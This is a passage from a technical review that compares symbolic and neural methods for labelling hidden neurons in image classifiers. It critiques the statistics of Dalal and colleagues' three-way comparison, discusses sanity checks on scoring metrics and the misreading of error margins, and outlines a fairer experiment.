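In their later study, Dalal and colleagues used annotated photographs for the test, which removed Google from the process but brought back the problem of missing tags. This is presumably why they first paid people to complete the annotations.

### Ways to fill the gaps

Adding a class such as "shop" to an ontology has no effect unless some picture has a tag that leads to it, so someone has to annotate pictures as well. Correcting the links would probably help more, because the existing tags could then produce sensible general labels. This is feasible for an ontology of SUMO's size, or for the small part of Wikipedia's hierarchy that the tags can reach.

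*Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) uses Wikimedia's knowledge graphs to collect examples of any concept a user wants to define, so it doesn't depend on existing tags. It reports that related concepts in a graph have similar directions in a network's activations, and takes this as direct evidence that the network organises concepts much as people do. Such agreement would be a good reason to trust this kind of hierarchy, but part of the similarity may come from using pictures from similar sources, because Ramaswamy and colleagues found almost unrelated directions for the same concept in two datasets.

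A method can also build the ontology from the network's behaviour. *OCCAM* (2026) does this for the outputs of image classifiers. It edits images to measure how much each concept contributes to a prediction, and stores the edited images and the scores in a graph. Users can query the graph to find out how concepts and classes are related, so nobody has to specify the relations in advance. This avoids Wikipedia's faulty links and keeps the evidence for each relation available. But the relations describe the classifier rather than the world, so the graph can't supply the fact that a crosswalk is a road feature.

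Changing a vocabulary takes much less work than any of these. A user of CLIP-Dissect can add a word in seconds, and La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concept of a shop by editing a list, but someone must first think of the word. More words aren't always better. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the concepts in explanations are often harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to detect than a bathroom. A network is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by first recognising objects it detects less well. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn.

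None of these repairs would alert an auditor that something is missing. A simple measurement can, namely the share of a unit's activity that its label leaves unexplained:

$$\text{remainder} = 1 - \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M|}$$

Here $M$ is the set of places or inputs where the unit is active, and $L$ is the set where the label applies. In La Rosa and Gilpin's bird classifier, the open-vocabulary labels covered on average 18.8% of the area where a neuron was most active, so the remainder was about 81%. Reporting the remainder beside each label would stop readers from taking "curved bird's bill" as a full account of a neuron. The off-target rate needs to be reported too, because a very broad label can make the remainder small.

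A large remainder can result from a concept missing from the vocabulary, an untagged object or a second meaning. The number doesn't distinguish between these causes, but a person can look at the inputs in the remainder. The measure works equally well for labels from a logic program and from a language model. It leaves out inputs on which the neuron is inactive, such as the spaniel pictures for the setter neuron, so an auditor also has to look at the inputs that suppress a neuron most.

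## Which labels describe the units better

Most researchers who propose a labelling method compare it with similar methods. Only Dalal and colleagues appear to have tested labels from an ontology, a language model and CLIP on the same units, the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of their scene classifier. They published the comparison in 2024 and an extended version in 2026. They concluded that concept induction performed best, but their tables support the opposite conclusion about equally well.

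### Two ways of counting

Each method proposed one label per neuron. All the labels then went through the Google Images test described earlier, which a label passes if at least 80% of its pictures activate the neuron. A significance test on held-out pictures followed.

| | Concept induction | GPT-4 | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons tested | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| Neurons whose label passed the first test | 20 | 27 | 8 |
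| Neurons whose label passed both tests, as published | 19 | 25 | 8 |
| Distinct labels that passed the first test | 19 | 14 | 5 |
| Neurons less active on their own label's pictures than on others | 11 | 4 | 31 |

Dalal and colleagues emphasise distinct labels, and by that count concept induction leads. GPT-4 leads by the number of neurons.

The published totals contain two errors, both to GPT-4's disadvantage. The paper reports 19, 12 and 5 distinct labels that passed both tests, but its tables contain 18, 14 and 5. GPT-4's label failed the second test on two neurons, but both labels passed on other neurons, so both should still be counted. One of those failures is probably a misprint. For neuron 31 the table gives $z = -2.4$ and $p = 0.164$, but a two-sided test with that $z$ gives about 0.016. GPT-4's other exact p-value is consistent with a two-sided test, so GPT-4's total is probably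 26 neurons.

A repeated label can be correct, even if a count of distinct labels excludes it for adding no new insight. GPT-4 labelled neurons 8, 29 and 36 "Bathroom", which counts as one label. Concept induction labelled them "shower_stall, cistern", "lid, soap_dispenser" and "tap, crapper", which count as three. All six labels passed the first test. If the three neurons respond to different bathroom fittings, concept induction's labels capture a difference that GPT-4's miss. If all three respond to bathrooms in general, concept induction gave one concept three names. Testing each neuron on the pictures for the other two neurons' concept induction labels would show which is true.

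The number of neurons is the more natural count for judging which labels describe the units better. GPT-4 leads on this count, but its lead could be due to chance. Labels from both methods passed the first test on 16 neurons, only GPT-4's passed on 11, and only concept induction's passed on 4. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time.

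CLIP-Dissect's results are strange because its labels did worse on their own pictures than on others for 31 of 48 neurons, when random labels should do so for about half. It labelled neuron 48 "bedroom", with a hit rate of 8.9%, while concept induction's "road" reached 100%. For neuron 54, its label "dining" reached 13.7% and concept induction's "skyscraper" reached 98.7%. CLIP can easily tell a road from a bedroom, and the method did well in its developers' own tests. A fault in the set-up, such as activations matched to the wrong pictures, would explain these errors better than a weakness in CLIP. Until somebody repeats the run, CLIP-Dissect's score of 8 out of 48 is weak evidence about the method.

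### The concept classifiers

Dalal and colleagues also asked whether the layer as a whole contains the proposed concepts. For each concept, they trained two classifiers, one with a linear boundary and one with a curved boundary, to distinguish pictures of it from other pictures using only the 64 activations. The table gives the average accuracy on test pictures. The row for CLIP-Dissect's best seven was recalculated from the published figures.

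| Concepts | Number | Linear | Curved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction, all | 69 | 0.915 | 0.915 |
| CLIP-Dissect, all | 22 | 0.916 | 0.926 |
| GPT-4, all | 21 | 0.876 | 0.889 |
| Concept induction, best 22 | 22 | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| CLIP-Dissect, best 7 | 7 | 0.956 | 0.970 |

With all concepts included, CLIP-Dissect does as well as concept induction or slightly better. Dalal and colleagues reply that concept induction supplied three times as many concepts, so they compare its best 22 with CLIP-Dissect's 22. But they picked concept induction's 22 after seeing the scores and kept all of CLIP-Dissect's, including the worst.

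Selection alone is enough to produce the gain. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best 32% average about 1.1 standard deviations above the overall mean, which here would raise the mean from 0.915 to about 0.965. The actual mean was 0.960. The best 32% of CLIP-Dissect's list, seven concepts, do about as well as concept induction's best 22.

GPT-4's average is lower partly because some of its labels are vague. "Indoor Home Setting" scored only 0.67 with the linear boundary, presumably because a search for it returns many kinds of rooms. GPT-4 scored significantly lower than each of the other methods at the 5% level with one type of boundary but not the other, which is weak evidence after six comparisons.

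A more basic problem is that the classifiers don't test the labels. "Restaurants" scored 0.958 with the linear boundary, although CLIP-Dissect gave that label to seven neurons and it was wrong for nearly all of them. "Paper towels" scored 0.917, although none of the pictures for "paper_towels, jar" activated the neuron with that label. CLIP-Dissect's list also includes "Valencia" and "Dallas", which scored 0.875 and 0.955 although they belong to none of the 48 neurons tested. Sixty-four numbers evidently contain enough information to separate most kinds of picture, whether or not any single neuron stands for the concept.

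### Unequal conditions

The three methods differed in much more than how they choose a label:

| | Concept induction | GPT-4 | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the pictures | object tags | object tags | the pictures themselves |
| Non-activating examples | all of them | one per class | no separate set |
| Human annotation | required | required | not required |
| Available words | tags and the classes above them | any | 20,000 common words |
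| Typical label | one or two objects | a kind of scene | a single word |

Much of the difference in generality comes from the prompt, which allowed both objects and scenes. GPT-4 mostly answered with scenes. The network was trained to recognise scenes, and the neurons come from the last layer before its output. Of the 27 GPT-4 labels that passed the first test, 22 name one of the network's ten output categories or something very close, such as "Street Scene" for "street". Only about four of concept induction's 20 labels do. GPT-4's neuron count is therefore higher partly because it guessed what the network was trained to do, which an auditor already knows. Asking only for objects might have produced fewer successes but more informative labels.

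Other details of the comparison favour one method or the other. GPT-4 produced three candidates per neuron, and the researchers kept one without explaining how they chose it, whereas concept induction always used its top-ranked expression. A label can also fail because the search returned poor pictures. People use "Living Room" in captions, but a search for "tanklid, slipper" has to find pictures that match two words hardly anyone uses together.

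The comparison is also out of date. CLIP dates from 2021 and GPT-4 from 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced both. Current models could read the full list of non-activating examples, which was too long for GPT-4's prompt. LINE, a newer labelling method by Zaigrajew and colleagues, doesn't need a word list from the user. The symbolic side is dated too, since ECII, the program behind concept induction, is older than both CLIP and GPT-4.

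### Scores that favour the wrong labels

Even under equal conditions, the first test would have been a poor way to compare the labels. Three labels for neuron 18 passed it with hit rates between 92% and 94%: "slope" from concept induction, "Outdoor Scenery" from GPT-4 and "dining" from CLIP-Dissect. All three also passed the second test. The neuron was active on 70% to 74% of the pictures for other labels, so almost any label starts close to the 80% pass mark.

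A hit rate also can't show that a label is too narrow, such as "dog" for the "pet" neuron described earlier. Neuron 56 may be a real example, if it responds to bathrooms in general. GPT-4 labelled it "Toilet Brush" (94.5%), and concept induction labelled it "flusher, soap_dish" (90.1%). Both labels passed, but their hit rates don't show that either is better than "bathroom".

Oikarinen and colleagues designed two sanity checks for this kind of fault. In the *missing-labels test*, they randomly remove the label for a neuron's matching concept from half of the inputs that have it, which makes the concept too narrow. In the *extra-labels test*, they add the label to random other inputs until it is twice as common, which makes the concept too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests.

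In an invented example of how the scores behave, a unit is active on 100 of 10,000 pictures, and the right concept is present in exactly those 100. AUC is defined as in INVERT, with ties counted as half.

| Concept | Hit rate | Accuracy | AUC | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right (100 pictures) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| too narrow (50 of the 100) | 1 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
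| too broad (the 100 and 100 others) | 0.50 | 0.990 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Hit rate and AUC change little or not at all when the concept is too narrow, and accuracy hardly changes with either error. Oikarinen and colleagues rescale every score to between 0 and 1 and count a drop only if it exceeds 0.001. For a concept present in one picture in a thousand, removing half of its marks lowers accuracy by 0.0005, so accuracy would fail the test. Rare concepts cause most of the failures, and many units in real networks are rarely active.

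To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. The researchers applied this standard to real neurons from vision and language models and to idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly. Five of the 18 scores passed: IoU, the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. Several of the scores that failed or gave unclear results are in common use:

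| Score | Where it has been used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | ECII's coverage | fails both tests |
| Hit rate | Dalal and colleagues' first test | misses labels that are too narrow |
| AUC, as in the example | INVERT, CoSy | misses labels that are too narrow |
| Difference in mean activation | CoSy | misses labels that are too narrow |
| Share of the most activating inputs that fit the label | most studies with human raters | misses labels that are too broad |
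| Correlation on top-activating and random inputs only | simulation scoring by Bills and colleagues | misses labels that are too broad |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | CLIP-Dissect, MILAN | depends on the settings |

The symbolic methods that search with IoU use a sound score, but ECII and INVERT don't. Most of the popular evaluations for neural labelling are also unsound.

These papers use "precision" and "recall" in opposite senses. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so the hit rate is *precision*. Dalal and colleagues treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, so the hit rate is *recall*. Both usages are legitimate, but "high recall" in one paper roughly means "high precision" in the other.

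Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how reliably each score ranks correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons whose concept is known, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, then cosine similarity at 0.87. Accuracy reached 0.72, and correlation on top-activating and random inputs only 0.66. IoU (0.81) was barely ahead of the hit rate (0.80). A score that can't detect overly narrow labels may still do well on this measure if few of the wrong candidates are narrower versions of the right one, but the choice between "bathroom" and "toilet brush" is between a broader label and a narrower one. Cosine similarity also has the weakness that it changes when a constant is added to all of a neuron's activations.

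### What an error margin means

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) argue in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* that a high hit rate isn't enough, and that researchers must also measure how a neuron responds to inputs its label doesn't describe. They give each label an *error margin*, which is the off-target rate at a chosen activation threshold. For neuron 62, labelled "buffet", the margin is 12.4% at a threshold of 20% of the maximum activation.

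The measurement is useful, but they misinterpret it. They say that when neuron 62 exceeds the threshold, it has detected a buffet, and that this detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. The 12.4% is the share of pictures *without* a buffet that activate the neuron. The share of activating pictures that lack a buffet is a different quantity, and it depends on how common buffets are. If $h$ is the hit rate, $o$ the off-target rate and $b$ the share of all pictures that show the concept, then

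$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + o\,(1-b)}$$

The crosswalk neuron has a hit rate of 88.7% and an off-target rate of 28.9%. If 50 out of 1,000 pictures show a crosswalk, about 44 of those 50 activate the neuron, and so do about 275 of the other 950. Only 44 of the 319 activating pictures, or 14%, show a crosswalk. Someone who mistook the off-target rate for the share of activating pictures without a crosswalk would expect 71%.

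| Share of pictures with a crosswalk | Share of activating pictures with a crosswalk |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 75% |

For the buffet neuron, if 5% of pictures show a buffet, at least 74% of the detections are wrong. (That assumes a hit rate of 83.6%, which is the figure for any activation at all. A threshold of 20% can only lower it.)

Raising the threshold to 40% of the maximum substantially reduces the crosswalk neuron's off-target rate, to 1.5% on Google's pictures. About 75% of the pictures that activate the neuron would then show a crosswalk if the hit rate stayed at 88.7%. On the ADE20K photographs, the off-target rate at that threshold is 9.8%, which lowers the share to 32%. Both shares are upper limits because the hit rate must also fall when the threshold rises.

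Combining neurons also helps. Four neurons have labels that include "skyscraper". If 5% of pictures show a skyscraper, one appears in only 7% of the pictures that activate neuron 54, but in 24% of those that activate all four neurons.

The misreading could affect users of ConceptLens, a public tool by Dalal and colleagues that lists the concepts detected in an uploaded picture, each with its error margin. According to the journal version, a lower percentage indicates higher confidence in the detection. That may be true when two concepts are equally common, but a rare concept with a small margin can easily be a less reliable detection than a common concept with a larger one.

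Their validation of the margins is also weaker than they suggest. They compared Google's pictures with the ADE20K photographs for 33 labels at four thresholds, expecting the off-target rates to be no higher on the photographs. Of these 132 comparisons, 72 were significant, and the researchers called those labels confirmed. But at the highest threshold, 11 of the 23 confirmed labels had a higher off-target rate on the photographs. This may have happened because the Mann–Whitney test compares the ranks of activations, not the share above a threshold. They then tested for an overall decrease in the 72 confirmed cases, leaving out the 60 that had failed.

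### Newer comparisons

Later studies use better scores or newer models, but none repeats the three-way comparison. The closest to a fair test is a crowdsourced study by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (also known as *Beyond Top Activations*). It scores each label by its correlation with activation over the whole dataset.

Doing this directly would cost about $600 per label, since three people would have to look at every picture. A small random sample might contain no pictures of a rare concept, so the researchers use *importance sampling*. SigLIP roughly estimates which pictures show the concept, and pictures that are likely to affect the correlation most are then more likely to go to the raters. The researchers correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each picture in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. SigLIP's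 mistakes therefore make the correlation estimate noisier but don't bias it. Importance sampling reduced the number of ratings about thirtyfold.

The raters had an error rate of about 13%, which produces many false positives when a concept is rare. If a concept is present in 10 of 1,000 pictures, a single rater will correctly mark about nine of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. The researchers correct for this with Bayes' rule, starting from the assumption that 1% of pictures show the concept. If two of three raters say yes, the probability that the concept is present is only 6%. If all three say yes, it is 75%. An alternative version starts from SigLIP's estimate for each picture instead, so its results depend partly on a neural model.

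Together, the two techniques cut the cost of the full study from an estimated $108,000 to $720. Linear Explanations produced the best labels on two vision models, beating recent methods based on language models. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. The result doesn't favour symbolic or neural labelling, because Linear Explanations can take its concepts from human annotations or from SigLIP. It suggests that the form of a label matters at least as much as its source. A weighted sum can express that a neuron responds more to dogs than to cats, and scoring by correlation gives credit for that.

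*CoSy*, a benchmark by Kopf and colleagues, tests labels from symbolic and neural methods on pictures that an image generator makes from each label. They checked the benchmark on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. On ResNet-18, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 and random ones 0.47. This supports using generated pictures, but random labels are easy to tell from correct ones. The check doesn't include labels that are slightly too narrow, which neither of *CoSy*'s two scores detects.

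Oikarinen and colleagues explain why evaluations with generated pictures tend to use these scores. The generated pictures show the concept, and the rest come from an ordinary dataset, where some pictures also show it but aren't marked as doing so. A score that is sensitive to missing marks would therefore underrate correct labels. The researchers suggest measuring the hit rate on generated pictures, having people judge how many of the pictures that activate the unit show the concept, and combining the two figures into an F1 score.

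*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) compares its own method with six earlier ones on two ImageNet classifiers, and its own scores best. Of the six, only Network Dissection is symbolic. For output neurons, the paper measures how close each label is in meaning to the correct one. The layer before has no correct labels, so the paper uses a "mean Activation Rate" there. If this is a kind of hit rate, as the name suggests, it too fails to detect when a label is too narrow.

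Two further studies suggest that symbolic and neural methods partly describe different things. Yan and colleagues applied their bootstrap to Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on the same ResNet-50, using 100 resampled datasets for each method. CLIP-Dissect's labels were more varied and more abstract. They included "birding" for a neuron where Network Dissection had missed that concept, but also "fostering" and "bibliographic", which are hard to picture. La Rosa and Gilpin object to comparing CLIP-Dissect with compositional explanations. CLIP-Dissect reduces a neuron's response to each image to a single activation and picks one concept, which may describe the entire image, as when it labelled one neuron with the indoor scene of an inn. A compositional explanation describes the *region* where the neuron is active, so both labels could be right about the same neuron.

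### What a fair comparison would need

The present evidence can't decide between symbolic and neural labels, but an experiment that could do so wouldn't be especially difficult.

An experiment comparing the methods should separate the effect of each method from the effect of its materials. Every method should label the same neurons from the same pictures, with all the non-activating examples available. Methods that work from tags should receive the same tags, and those that choose from a list should use the same list. Each method should produce two labels per neuron, one for an object and one for a scene, so that differences in generality aren't mistaken for differences in quality. A second round could give each method its usual materials. The gap between the rounds would show how much of a method's success comes from its background knowledge. The neural methods should include a current language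 model and a recent method such as LINE, and the symbolic methods should include ECII and the guaranteed search for formulas. Methods that describe regions need a separate comparison, scored on regions.

The neurons should come from several layers and more than one network. Some should be output neurons, because their correct labels are known and can be used to detect a faulty set-up like the one that may have affected CLIP-Dissect. For the last hidden layer, the experiment should include a simple baseline that labels each neuron with the output category it follows most closely. An auditor learns nothing new about the layer from a method that can't beat this baseline.

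A comparison should test all the labels on the same pictures, drawn at random from a collection not used in the labelling. People who don't know where a label came from should judge whether it applies to each picture. The main score should be one that passed both sanity checks, such as correlation, reported alongside the hit rate and off-target rate. Testing the labels on a second collection would show whether they hold for other kinds of picture. Methods should also be allowed to return no label, since some neurons may not respond to anything people have a name for.

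Fifty neurons are too few to reliably detect a difference as large as the 11 to 4 split between GPT-4 and concept induction. If the true difference between two methods were that large, about 120 neurons would give an 80% chance of detecting it. At the crowdsourced study's rate of roughly $4 per label, testing three labels for each of those neurons would cost less than $1,500.
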